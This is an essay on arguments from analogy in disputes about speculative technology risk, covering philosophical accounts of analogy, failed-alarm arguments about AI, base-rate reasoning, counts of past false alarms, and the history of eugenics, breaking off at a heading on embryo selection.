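# Historical and cultural analogies in arguments about speculative technology risk

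## How an argument from analogy works

An argument from analogy draws a conclusion about an unfamiliar case from its likeness to a familiar one. Such arguments are common in disputes about speculative technology risk, which is possible harm from a current or future form of a technology. Because the harm has not yet occurred, nobody can estimate it from past instances. Some critics of alarm about artificial intelligence compare that alarm to belief in ghosts, a widespread fear of something that does not exist, with ordinary psychological causes. Others compare the movements that promote or fear advanced AI to eugenics, the attempt to improve human heredity by controlling who has children. People who want governments to act on AI often compare it to the atomic bomb.

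Arguments about speculative technology depend heavily on comparison because there is no record of past accidents to study. An insurer sets car premiums by counting accidents, but nobody can count disasters from machines that do not exist yet. Engineers can test current systems, and theorists can reason from general principles. But anyone who applies a test result to a later, more capable system is also making a comparison, because they assume it will resemble the current one in the ways that matter. Archaeologists have a similar problem with the past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of unusual marks on the necks of Moche clay pots from the Peruvian Andes. Potters in Peru today make similar marks to identify their own work in a shared kiln, and that similarity may be the only way to learn what the ancient marks meant.

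People who start from different comparisons can agree on much and still reach opposite conclusions. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks public arguments about AI risk into separate claims, examines those of the machine-learning researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable, and they mostly do not dispute the current facts. LeCun compares AI to the turbojet, which engineers made safe by improving it step by step. Yampolskiy compares permanently safe AI to a perpetual motion machine, which no amount of improvement will produce.

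### Source, target and table

The usual statement of the argument has three lines:

1. The source, S, resembles the target, T, in certain known respects.
2. S has a further feature, Q.
3. So, plausibly, T has Q as well, or something like it.

The source is the familiar case and the target is the disputed one. A much-discussed example comes from the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, who argued in 1785 for life on other planets. They orbit the sun and take their light from it, as the Earth does, and several have moons and turn on an axis. Reid thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that living creatures inhabit them. The philosopher of science Mary Hesse later set out arguments of this kind in two columns. With Mars as the target, and with one difference added that Reid did not list, his argument looks like this:

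| | Earth (source) | Mars (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Known similarities | orbits the sun | orbits the sun |
| | has a moon | has moons |
| | turns on its axis | turns on its axis |
| | subject to gravity | subject to gravity |
| Known difference | much of the surface above freezing | mostly far below freezing |
| Inferred similarity | supports life | may support life |

Hesse called the relations across a row, the similarities and differences between the two planets, horizontal. The relations down a column are vertical. They hold inside one domain, and for Hesse they are usually causal, as when sunlight keeps a planet warm enough for life. John Maynard Keynes's *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) had already named what goes in the rows. It calls the qualities that the cases are known to share the "known positive analogy". The known differences are the negative analogy. Whatever is true of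 the source but not known to be true or false of the target belongs to the neutral analogy. For Reid, life on Mars was in the neutral analogy, and his argument was meant to give people some reason to move it out.

Reid's argument looks respectable across the rows, which compare the Earth with the other planets, but has very little support down the Earth column, which should connect the Earth's features to life. Reid does not explain how having a moon or turning on an axis would lead to life. The Earth's moon travels round the sun, turns, obeys gravity and gets plenty of light, yet nothing lives there, so such features are not enough. Hesse discussed almost exactly this case in a passage that the philosopher John Norton quotes in *The Material Theory of Induction*. She asked when one could argue from human beings on the Earth to human beings on the moon. She answered that the argument is strong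 if the shared features help to cause the presence of humans here, and weak or invalid if the moon's differences from the Earth tend to prevent it.

Counting similarities does not repair the argument. John Stuart Mill held that if two things agree in nine of their ten known properties, the chance that they agree in another is nine in ten. But there is no settled way to count properties (is "orbits the sun" one property, or several?), and the properties compared are not a random sample, because an advocate lists similarities and a critic lists differences. Many similarities also have no bearing on the conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", among swans, follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with", among line segments. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent line segments to do so.

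### Bartha's two conditions

Hesse's remedy was to require a causal link in the source. Benjamin Franklin's reasoning about lightning shows that this is a little too strict. In 1749 Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory. Points attract the fluid, so he predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning. He knew of no causal connection between this attraction and the other twelve properties, only that they went together, but his argument was still good. *Norton's material theory of analogy* (Bartha 2020) therefore allows several kinds of link, including explanations, functions and statistical relations, and sets two conditions. Prior association requires the arguer to state a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the one to be inferred. Potential for generalization requires that there be no compelling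 reason to deny that the same connection could hold in the target.

An example from geometry illustrates these conditions. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. By analogy, one might guess that of all boxes with a given total edge length, the cube has the largest volume. In the source case, a proof links equal sides to the largest area. If the two sides x and y of a rectangle add up to a constant c, the area is x(c − x), which is greatest when x = y = c/2. The proof uses formulas for area and perimeter, the assumption that the perimeter is fixed, and a rule from calculus for finding a maximum. Boxes have a counterpart to each of these, so the guess is a good one even before anyone proves it, and the third dimension doesn't weaken the analogy, despite seeming like a large difference.

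Bartha calls the features that are essential to the link the critical factors, X₁ to Xₙ. An analogy passes his test if the arguer knows that the counterpart of at least one critical factor holds in the target, and knows of none that fails there. Other differences do not count against the analogy, and some even support its conclusion. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which gives some reason to look for simple life on Mars. Mars was warmer three and a half billion years ago, which made it less like Antarctica but a better candidate for life.

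Bartha's second condition concerns only known differences, so a factor whose status in the target is unknown does not count against the argument. The status of most critical factors may be unknown for a machine that nobody has built, so an analogy can meet the condition simply because nobody has been able to check them.

### Norton's objection

Norton thinks the search for a general schema is a mistake. The three-line form allows bad arguments, so philosophers add conditions. The richer forms still leave some step to intuition, so philosophers add more conditions, and he sees no reason for this to stop. His examples of failure are useful because the arguments looked good. Galileo saw depressions on the moon that resembled seas, and other observers saw lines on Mars that resembled canals. Sound and water waves both travel through a medium, so physicists supposed that light must have one too,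 the ether. Hesse's causal requirement would not have ruled out any of these arguments, since a medium does carry sound. People now know these analogies are false because they learned the facts in other ways.

Norton argues that each good inference from analogy depends on a particular fact, which he calls the fact of analogy. His simplest example is Galileo's inference that the moon has mountains. Through the telescope, Galileo saw points of light appear in the dark part of the moon, ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, then grow and join it, much as the rising sun lights mountain peaks before it reaches the plain. The fact of analogy here is that straight rays of sunlight make shadows on the moon as they do on the Earth. Given that fact, the bright points must be high ground, and Galileo could use the geometry of triangles to calculate that the highest was about four miles up. The Earth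 hardly matters to the reasoning, and Norton remarks that a face turning towards a lantern, with the tip of the nose lit first, would have worked as well. If someone doubts an inference like this, Norton advises investigating the fact of analogy rather than scoring similarities.

Bartha agrees that no universal schema exists and that Norton is right about Galileo. He objects that the unifying fact is often what people are trying to find out. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought atoms might give off light at fixed frequencies the way a tuning fork gives off sound, and they looked for whole-number ratios between the frequencies. That atoms behave like tuning forks was their conjecture, and they had no independent evidence for it. It turned out to be wrong, but it was reasonable to test.

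Most disputes about future technology resemble the tuning fork example more than the mountains example. If someone had already established a law covering both nuclear weapons and advanced AI, that law would settle the matter and nobody would need the comparison. Bartha therefore seems right that people may argue by analogy before they have established the underlying fact. But a weaker form of Norton's advice still applies. Someone who offers a comparison should be able to name the fact that would have to hold in both cases and say what would count as evidence for it.

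### Two meanings of "plausible"

The word "plausible" in the conclusion has two meanings, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises keeping separate. A plausible hypothesis may be one that passes a first screening and deserves investigation, or one that has some degree of probability. Joseph Priestley's 1769 hypothesis about electricity was plausible in the first sense. There is no gravitational force inside a hollow shell of uniform density, and there is no electrical influence inside a hollow charged sphere, so perhaps electrical force, like gravity, weakens with the square of the distance. The analogy gave physicists a reason to test this law out of a great many possible ones, but did not show how likely it was to be true.

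It is harder to tell which meaning Reid intended. "Not unreasonable" sounds like the first, but in his preface he called it quite probable that creatures live on the other planets, while admitting complete ignorance of their nature and powers. Among later readers, Susan Stebbing found the argument suggestive because it concluded so little, while Mill dismissed it because people knew so little about the planets. They may not have disagreed, since Stebbing's verdict fits the question of whether to look for such creatures and Mill's fits the question of how much to believe in them.

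Keynes noticed that a belief can be the most reasonable one available and still be less likely than not. In arguments about risk, the gap between reasonable and probable is wide, because the decision to investigate a danger depends on the size of the possible harm as well as its probability. A person can consistently want research into a danger they think will probably never arise, so showing that the danger is improbable does not by itself show that the research is pointless.

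### Five jobs for a comparison

A comparison between very unlike things may still be useful for some purposes. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of work that compares AI with nuclear technology, found that the comparison serves several functions that do not require the two to be identical, such as supplying concepts and cautionary lessons. In disputes about untried technology, five purposes of comparison need to be considered separately, because a comparison can serve one well and fail at another.

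The least demanding use of an analogy is to show that something is possible. One real case is enough if the arguer describes it correctly and nothing known about the target technology rules out the same outcome. The atomic bomb shows that a discovery in physics can lead to a weapon that destroys cities within six or seven years. This would be true even if no other technology ever did the same, so the example can't establish how likely another technology is to do so.

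People sometimes use comparisons to estimate the odds of an outcome from its base rate, which is how often it occurred in a reference class, the group of past cases to which they assign the new one. If k out of n earlier cases had the outcome, k/n is a starting estimate for the next. Someone who remarks that past alarms came to nothing is arguing this way, even without giving a number. The arguer must choose the class without regard to the answer it will give and count its members fairly, including forgotten cases. The new case must also have no known feature that makes the outcome much more or less likely than it was in the others. A single precedent is not enough to establish a base rate. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports this "n=1 problem", which it takes from Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), as one of several methodological limits.

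A third use of analogy is to transfer a mechanism, and here Bartha's conditions apply in full. In LeCun's comparison with the turbojet, the mechanism is repeated repair, in which engineers could watch an engine fail, find the fault and build a better one. Yampolskiy replies that existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future, allow no second chance. If he is right, developers cannot make AI safe through repeated repair, however much AI resembles the turbojet in other respects. According to *Why They Disagree*, LeCun responds that good AIs could counter rogue ones and so keep mistakes recoverable. Yampolskiy's own comparison is with perpetual motion, which the laws of thermodynamics forbid, so he needs a comparably firm reason why nobody could make an AI permanently safe.

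The ghost comparison, by contrast, is usually meant to explain a belief away. People who use it claim that certain habits of mind would make people believe in ghosts whether or not ghosts existed, and that the same habits produce the fear of AI. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, an argument that a belief is unsupported because its cause has nothing to do with whether it is true. It requires evidence that the cause would operate whether or not the belief were true, and that this cause is at work in the disputed case. The believers must also have no independent grounds for their belief. Otherwise the argument commits the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim true or false only by its origin. Even a completely successful debunking argument only removes the support for a belief, which may still be true.

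In *A Treatise on Probability*, Keynes retells a story about farmers in Poland who went back to wooden ploughshares because a run of bad harvests had followed the arrival of iron ones. He argues that their method did not differ from that of science, and that their conclusion may have had some real probability for them. So a debunker who uses a past belief as the source of an analogy cannot treat that belief as irrational merely because it proved false.

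The fifth use of analogy is to give a moral warning, and the standard example is the comparison to eugenics. Here the link in the source is a reason rather than a cause. The person giving the warning has to say what made eugenics wrong, then show that the disputed practice has the same feature or is likely to acquire it. A shared origin or vocabulary matters only if the disputed practice also inherited the objectionable feature.

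Courts openly reason by analogy. In 1932 the House of Lords found a ginger beer manufacturer liable to a consumer who became ill because of a dead snail in the bottle. The manufacturer could have foreseen such harm, and the consumer had no chance to examine the contents. A later court extended the principle to an engineering firm whose negligent repair caused a lift to collapse. The principle did not cover a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew of its defects. The outcomes depended on the chance to inspect rather than on overall resemblance, since a lift is no more like a bottle of ginger beer than a crane is.

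### Analogy, metaphor and framing

An analogy matches a system of relations in one case with one in another, so that people can apply inferences from one case to the other. A metaphor describes one thing in terms of another, as in "time is a commodity", and may suggest such inferences without anyone stating them. Framing presents a subject in a way that makes some of its features more noticeable and others less so, and it doesn't require a second case.

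Which comparison comes to mind depends heavily on surface resemblance. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, describes an experiment by Trench and Minervino in which participants had to devise a persuasive analogy for a new situation. Each situation shared its underlying structure with the plot of a popular film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70% of participants recalled and used the film, compared with 30% when only the structure matched. Gentner adds that this reliance on appearances is often harmless, because things that look alike in ordinary life tend to share relations too, and that people get better at finding purely structural matches as they gain expertise in a field.

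## Coffee, overpopulation and other alarms that failed

People who doubt that advanced AI is dangerous often argue that earlier generations feared overpopulation, global cooling or some new habit, that the disaster never came, and that the fear of AI must therefore be mistaken too. According to one version that circulated online in 2024, kings and queens once feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, but everyone now knows that coffee is safe, and AI will turn out to be safe as well.

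The blogger Scott Alexander attacked this reasoning that year on his site, Astral Codex Ten. He had heard it so often from intelligent people that he called their existence "a genuine philosophical mystery". He compared it to arguing that because someone once wrongly denied that halibut are fish, AI must be a fish too. Alexander tried reading the argument as shorthand for a general rule, but no rule fitted the examples. "Most technologies turn out fine" doesn't cover overpopulation or global cooling, which are not technologies. "The world never ends" doesn't cover them either, because the people who raised those alarms expected many deaths rather than everyone's, and nobody thought coffee would end the world. He added in a footnote that coffee may not have been a false alarm for the monarchs who feared it, because meetings in coffee houses contributed to the Glorious Revolution in England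 and to the French Revolution.

### Longer lists

James A. Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. The list in his essay *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* includes a 1964 announcement in the *New Republic* that the world had entered an age of famine, an early 1970s claim that the Earth could not sustain four billion people (it now has eight billion), peak oil, the energy crisis and the zombie apocalypse. Lewis makes one exception, for nuclear war, which he thinks did pose an existential threat and taught the public to expect the same of other technologies. He assumes the warnings about AI are false and spends most of the essay on why people make them.

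Some of the failed alarms Lewis lists are weak examples. One is the zombie apocalypse, which nobody forecast. He also compares a 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions with the seven million deaths from Covid-19. But seven million is roughly the number of deaths that governments reported. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 alone, so the prediction was not far off.

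Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, cited "the zero percent historical success rate of apocalyptic predictions" in his March 2017 Scientific American column, *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*. He also argued that an AI catastrophe would require a long chain of events, any of which might fail, and that people wrongly imagine machines with human drives and emotions. He combined the zero percent figure with the premise that AI had developed slowly, and concluded that engineers had plenty of time to build in safeguards. Progress since 2017 has invalidated the premise of slow development, so his conclusion now depends more on the historical record.

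Ben Landau-Taylor gives the most careful version of this argument in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026). He finds no popular fear before the First World War that technology would destroy civilization. Some Victorian intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but the public took little notice. After 1918 people feared ever more powerful weapons, then nuclear explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. Alongside these came fears of overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution, global warming and finally AI. In his account, the process usually begins with thinkers who describe something that really would destroy civilization if it went far enough. Some of them then make looser assumptions and describe it vividly as happening within a decade or two, and journalists, activists and novelists drop the caveats. The public loses interest after twenty or thirty years, usually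 without anyone having refuted the original argument.

Landau-Taylor argues that the mistake is inferring "soon" from "possible in principle". He accepts that technology's destructive power keeps growing, and he recommends judging each prediction on its technical merits rather than inferring that AI is safe. His conclusion is therefore much weaker than Lewis's or Shermer's. If he is right, the popularity of a doomsday story is poor evidence that it is true, but the technical case for it could still be strong or weak.

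### Why one example proves so little

Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay considers three charitable readings of the coffee argument. He looked hard for one partly because he had once admired an argument of the same form, about the physicists Rutherford and Szilard, that came from his own side of the debate.

The example might be meant as an existence proof that a widespread fear can be wrong. But that refutes only someone who is completely certain, and few people on either side claim to be. Alexander compares it to telling someone who expects to lose the lottery that somebody else once won, which they already knew and which is consistent with expecting to lose.

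Perhaps the coffee example is meant to remind listeners of the panics over marijuana and violent video games, and so of how often people worry about nothing. A different example would remind them of tobacco, lead in petrol and the opioid OxyContin, where people worried too little or too late. Deciding which set of examples to trust requires knowing which mistake is more common, and Alexander puts the prospects of finding out "somewhere between 'nobody has done it' and 'impossible in principle'". He is a little too pessimistic, because several researchers have tried to count, though their results disagree badly. He makes the same objection to people who say that humans are biased towards alarm, since it is just as easy to name a bias towards ignoring unpleasant news.

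On the last reading, coffee is one piece of evidence among many. Good tanks are some evidence that Russia will win its war in Ukraine, though not proof, and enough such facts make a case. How much each fact counts depends on how the speaker found it. Two evenly matched armies differ in perhaps a hundred respects, and each will be ahead in some, so a partisan who searches for a Russian advantage will find one whoever is going to win. Someone who picked one respect at random and found Russia ahead would learn slightly more. Alexander doubts that we would learn much about AI even from a randomly chosen historical alarm, given how much other evidence there is about what is dangerous.

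### Picked cases and sampled cases

Probability theory makes this point about searching exact. Suppose a listener gives the AI alarm a 10% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9. A critic then produces a false alarm from the past. By Bayes's rule:

new odds = old odds × P(example if the AI alarm is true) ÷ P(example if it is false)

The fraction on the right is called the likelihood ratio. History contains many false alarms, so a critic who looks for one will find it whether or not AI is dangerous. Both probabilities are therefore close to 1, so the ratio is too, and the odds stay at 1 to 9. Ten more examples found in the same way would not change the odds, and neither would ten true alarms, such as thalidomide and asbestos, that someone on the other side went looking for.

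Things change if the critic doesn't choose the cases. Suppose someone draws 20 alarms fairly from a complete list, and 2 turn out to have been true. If every possible rate of true alarms seemed equally likely beforehand, the estimate for the next alarm is:

(2 + 1) ÷ (20 + 2) = 3/22, or about 14%

The extra 1 and 2 come from that starting assumption, and they keep a small sample from producing a probability of exactly zero. Even if all 20 alarms had been false, the estimate would be 1/22, or about 4.5%. Twenty cases still leave a lot of uncertainty, since with 2 true alarms there is a 95% probability that the underlying rate is between about 3% and 30%.

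The 14% is only a starting estimate. If the evidence about AI itself is four times as likely to appear when the alarm is true as when it is false, the odds rise from 3:19 to 12:19, a probability of about 39%. Even a 14% chance might not be reassuring, given the size of the possible harm.

### Disasters that leave nobody to count

Predictions of human extinction can't be scored like other predictions, because nobody would be left to record one that came true. In *Apocalypse now?*, a study of climate forecasts, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) write that apocalyptic forecasts "are observed only in their failure".

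Suppose that humanity has passed through 20 independent dangers. If each had a 10% chance of ending the species, the chance of surviving all of them was 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If each had a 1% chance, it was about 82%. Ordinarily, survival would favour the 1% estimate by almost seven to one. But anyone who counts past dangers must live in a world that survived them, and so would find no extinctions under either hypothesis. On this reasoning, the likelihood ratio is 1 again.

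Philosophers disagree about whether the selection effect cancels the evidence completely. If every member of a firing squad misses, the prisoner could not have observed any other outcome, but he still has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss. Even so, the absence of past extinctions is not the same kind of evidence as a run of ordinary failed forecasts. At most, the selection effect removes a reason for feeling safe, without making extinction any more likely.

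The argument that nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of extinction doesn't excuse failed forecasts of famine or war. A famine that killed a tenth of humanity would leave survivors to record it. When the zoologist Paul Ehrlich predicted mass starvation in the 1970s and it did not come, that was an ordinary failed forecast, and it counts against the methods behind it. This is a problem for Shermer's column in Scientific American, which doesn't define "apocalyptic". If the word covers only the end of humanity, anyone who checked the record was bound to find a success rate of zero. If it also covers mass death, the rate is not zero, and Alexander gives AIDS as one prophecy that came true.

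### Three counts

The nearest thing to a fair sample is Allan Mazur's review of 31 warnings about technology from 1948 to 1971. Mazur, of Syracuse University, took the cases from Edward Lawless's 1977 book on public controversies over technology and checked a generation later which warnings had held up. He judged 18 valid and 13 mistaken, according to Resources for the Future's *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a notice of Mazur's book. By the formula above, the next warning would have a 58% chance of being valid. This sample is much better than a list drawn up to win an argument, because Mazur did not select the cases himself and most of the scientific arguments had been settled by the time he judged them.

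Mazur also looked for signs that might have distinguished the valid warnings at the time. The valid warnings came more often from ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution than from government officials or campaigners, and more often appeared on their own than in the middle of other scares. The amount of media hype did not distinguish them from false alarms. If that also holds for larger dangers, public excitement of the kind Landau-Taylor describes neither discredits nor supports a warning.

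In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 alarms that critics had called false. They collected the cases from books, articles and interviews, and checked each against scientific reviews. Their chapter appeared in the European Environment Agency's 2013 report *Late lessons from early warnings*, most of which concerns dangers that governments ignored for too long. Four of the 88 cases met both of their conditions for a false alarm: regulators had acted on a suspected risk, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist.

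| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | acid rain |
| Evidence still undecided | 32 | mobile phones |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics looked at only one of several risks | 7 | nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk could create another | 6 | nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm that led to regulation | 4 | saccharin |

Besides saccharin, the confirmed cases were food irradiation, southern corn leaf blight and swine flu. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu that resembled the deadly virus of 1918, and one died. Experts noted that no new strain had ever appeared without a major epidemic, and some believed that epidemics came every eleven years, with the next due in 1977. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had been vaccinated when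 officials suspended the programme, after reports linked the vaccine to a rare neurological disease. The epidemic never came. The experts had themselves argued from a base rate of 100 per cent, but it rested on very few cases.

The figure of 4 in 88 is the share of the critics' accusations that Hansen and Tickner upheld, not the share of all alarms that were false. It also covers only unnecessary regulation, so it leaves out groundless fears that regulators ignored. The eleven unregulated alarms include the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which is clearly false. If all eleven were groundless, the total would rise from 4 to 15, or 17%. If the 32 undecided cases were groundless too, it would be 47, or 53%. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed dangers, but they did not count the missed dangers in the same way.

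Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) had published the same count earlier. Cox (2007) sharply criticised it in *Regulatory False Positives*, objecting that their criteria classed many uncertain risks as real without evidence of actual harm. For example, Cox argued, they had treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and disputed statistical associations as proven causes. Some of the classifications do look questionable. The 28 "real" risks include monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that food regulators generally consider safe. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but they stand by the main result.

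The forecasting researchers Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, who reject alarm about climate change, searched the literature and asked experts for past alarms that resembled it. They received 71 suggestions and kept 26 in which experts, politicians and the media had endorsed a forecast of environmental catastrophe and someone had called for strong action. Green (2011), in *The Global Warming Alarm*, reported that none of the 26 forecasts was accurate, that governments acted in 23 cases, and that the action did harm in 20. Armstrong, Green and Soon (2011), in *Research on Forecasting for the Manmade Global Warming Alarm*, presented these findings to a committee of the US Congress and recommended ending government funding of climate research.

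The list of 26 includes lead in petrol, asbestos and second-hand smoke as false alarms, according to the part reproduced by The Hockey Schtick (2010), a blog hostile to mainstream climate science. *Past Alarmism and the Future of Manmade Global Warming* (2011), a PJ Media article that Green co-wrote, suggests how such hazards could qualify. It accepts that mercury is harmful in high doses, but treats the warning about mercury in fish as false on the grounds that the forecasters extrapolated to low doses and frightened mothers away from a healthy food. Hansen and Tickner list mercury in fish as a real risk.

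The statistician Andrew Gelman, who had worked on radon in homes during the 1990s, liked the general approach and checked the two cases he knew about. In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, Gelman (2013) found that Green and Armstrong had scored the radon forecast −1, meaning an effect in the wrong direction. Taken literally, that would mean radon in houses saves lives. The usual estimate is that radon causes several thousand additional cancers a year in the United States, and Hansen and Tickner count it as a real hazard. Gelman also doubted whether hazards with limited potential harm, like radon and power lines, belong in the same class as global warming.

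Green and Armstrong used their 26 cases to predict that the climate alarm would prove false too. Global temperatures continued to rise, with new records in 2014, 2015 and 2016. Even perfectly sampled and coded cases would have given only a base rate, which cannot outweigh the direct evidence climate scientists already had about what carbon dioxide does.

### Warnings that people acted on

In the Palladium essay, Landau-Taylor counts pollution among the failed prophecies of the 1970s but also explains why this one failed. Wealthy countries made industry clean its smoke and treat its waste, and manufacturers replaced the chlorofluorocarbons that were damaging the ozone layer. If someone warns that a disaster will happen unless people act, and people do act, the absence of the disaster does not show that the warning was wrong.

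In the 26 cases that Green describes, governments acted in 23 and the predicted catastrophe did not follow. This could be because all the alarms were false, but also because the action worked. Someone who checks only whether the disaster happened therefore cannot tell a prevented disaster from one that was never going to happen.

The Y2K computer fault shows how hard it can be to tell a false alarm from a disaster that was prevented. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and engineers expected failures when 99 became 00. Companies and governments paid for extensive repairs, and little went wrong. Sceptics note that countries which did less also escaped serious trouble. However, those countries may have relied less on old computers, and they benefited from repairs to software that American firms sold everywhere. Engineers had a better test than comparing countries,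 because they could set a machine's clock in advance to just before midnight on 31 December 1999 and see what failed. Such evidence about the mechanism makes it possible to assess a warning without waiting for the disaster or abandoning the repairs.

Ehrlich can't defend his forecast by saying that people acted in time to prevent the famine. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), he wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever crash programmes people began. Farmers then fed a much larger population with higher-yielding crops, an outcome he had ruled out.

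### Forecasts that have not come due

Several other warnings on the usual lists of failed alarms have not failed yet, because the time or conditions they specified haven't arrived. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) used a computer model of population, industry, food, resources and pollution. It offered scenarios rather than dated predictions, as Landau-Taylor acknowledges, and projected that growth would reach its limits at some point within a hundred years. He still treats it as refuted, since food, metals and fuels are more plentiful now than when it appeared. That does count against the model's assumptions, but the hundred years have not passed.

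Nuclear winter is a similar case. In the 1980s scientists calculated that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight for years and cause a worldwide famine. The Palladium essay cites two observations against this forecast. Smoke from the Kuwaiti oil fires of 1991 did not rise as predicted, and smoke from the Canadian wildfires of 2017 left the stratosphere sooner than the models implied. But sunlight also warmed the Canadian smoke and lifted it roughly ten kilometres higher, which is the process that the theory of nuclear winter depends on. Climate scientists still publish estimates in which a large nuclear war starves billions of people. The 1980s forecast has not been tested, because it describes what would happen after a nuclear war and there has not been one.

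Landau-Taylor also says the fear that warming will make the planet uninhabitable has no scientific basis. Researchers disagree about how much research such extremes deserve. Luke Kemp and colleagues argued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that social collapse or extinction through climate change is "a dangerously underexplored topic". In *Are we focusing too little on a climate apocalypse?*, Pielke describes the reply he wrote with two co-authors and argues that research already emphasizes extreme scenarios. No observation so far has settled the disagreement.

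### Warnings that came half true

Some writers defend past pessimists as often right about the facts. Books did make people value memory less, and recorded entertainment did displace singing together at home. Later generations don't mind, because these changes also altered what people care about. Critics answer that these defenders also cherry-pick examples, since people who said Dungeons & Dragons would lead children to Satanism were wrong. Critics also distinguish warnings of moral decline from warnings of extinction, because a society can come to approve of losing its old customs, but nobody would be left to approve of an extinction.

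The fear of modern weapons between the world wars is harder to score. The First World War had shown what industry could do to armies, and many people reasoned that the next war would be worse. In the 1920s this fear drew statesmen to the League of Nations and to the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships. Most writers named no particular weapon. Olaf Stapledon's novel *Last and First Men* (1930) has poison gas wipe out the population of Europe. Others had bombers in mind. During a debate on disarmament in the British parliament in 1932, Clement Attlee said that civilization would be wiped out unless nations restrained air warfare. Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister, told the House that European civilization would be wiped out in the next war, and by air power more than any other force. (The Palladium essay calls Attlee prime minister at the time. He was then in opposition,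 and took that office in 1945.)

The war came seven years later. Bombers burned large parts of London, Dresden and Tokyo, and the war ended with two atomic bombs. Yet civilization survived, and within about a decade Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki had more people than before the war. Landau-Taylor estimates that the war killed around 7% of Europe's population, about the same share as the Thirty Years' War, and that new weapons such as tanks and aircraft caused less than a tenth of the deaths. He exaggerates when he says that bullets and artillery shells did almost all the killing, since hunger, disease and the gas chambers killed many millions. But he is right that people overestimated the damage bombers would do. In 1937 British planners feared that an air offensive could kill 600,000 people in sixty days, but German air attacks killed about 60,000 British civilians in the whole war.

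Baldwin predicted that air attack on cities would be terrible, which it was, and that it would finish European civilization, which it did not. Whether he counts as wrong depends on which claim one judges. Alexander's essay in Astral Codex Ten lists the Second World War among the prophecies of mass death that came true, while Landau-Taylor puts the same fears first in his series of failed predictions. Someone who dismissed Baldwin in 1932 because civilization had survived every earlier war would have been right that it would survive the next one, but would have been unprepared for the deadliest war in history.

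## Eugenics in the debate over genetic selection

Early twentieth-century eugenics was partly a response to its supporters' fear that people with poor heredity were having too many children and that national intelligence would fall. The British psychologist Raymond Cattell predicted such a fall in 1937, but the ten-year-olds he tested in Leicester in 1949 scored slightly higher than those he had tested there earlier. By then governments had sterilised hundreds of thousands of people. Critics of genetic technology use this history to warn that choosing or editing embryos may be wrong in the way eugenics was wrong, even if the technology does everything its makers promise. They rarely cite it as an example of a failed forecast.

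### From Galton to the Nazi programme

The English scientist Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 and defined it as "the science of improving stock", which covered careful mating and anything else that helped "the more suitable races or strains of blood" to prevail. *Looking into the shadow* (Cavaliere, 2018), a study of how bioethicists use this history, describes a movement that attracted socialists, liberals, feminists and conservatives, in Latin America and China as well as in Europe and North America. American eugenicists held contests for the fittest family and supported limits on immigration. In Latin America, many eugenicists believed that parents pass on traits they acquire during their lives, so they tried to improve living conditions.

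Indiana passed the first sterilisation law in 1907. Virginia followed in 1924, and its officials chose to test the law in court on Carrie Buck, a teenager whose foster parents had sent her to a state institution after she became pregnant. She later said that their nephew had raped her. Her mother already lived in the institution, and a social worker testified that Buck's baby, who was about seven months old, did not look quite normal. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court allowed Buck's sterilisation by eight votes to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote, "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." Buck's daughter later made her school's honour roll and died at the age of eight.

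In *Buck v. Bell*, Holmes argued by analogy that if a state may compel vaccination, it may also cut the Fallopian tubes. But the precedent he cited had upheld a five-dollar fine on a man who refused a smallpox vaccine during an epidemic. The Court has never formally overruled *Buck v. Bell*. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under sterilisation laws, most of them before the 1970s and about a third of them in California. Sweden, governed for most of the period by Social Democrats, sterilised about 63,000, some of whom had wanted the operation.

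The Nazi government passed a sterilisation law in July 1933, borrowing from a model statute by the American eugenicist Harry Laughlin. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, Germany sterilised about 400,000 people. In 1939 doctors and officials began killing disabled people. They killed about 70,000 in gas chambers by August 1941, and historians put the total at around 250,000 by the end of the war. Staff from this programme later ran the death camps at Belzec, Sobibor and Treblinka.

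### What embryo companies can do

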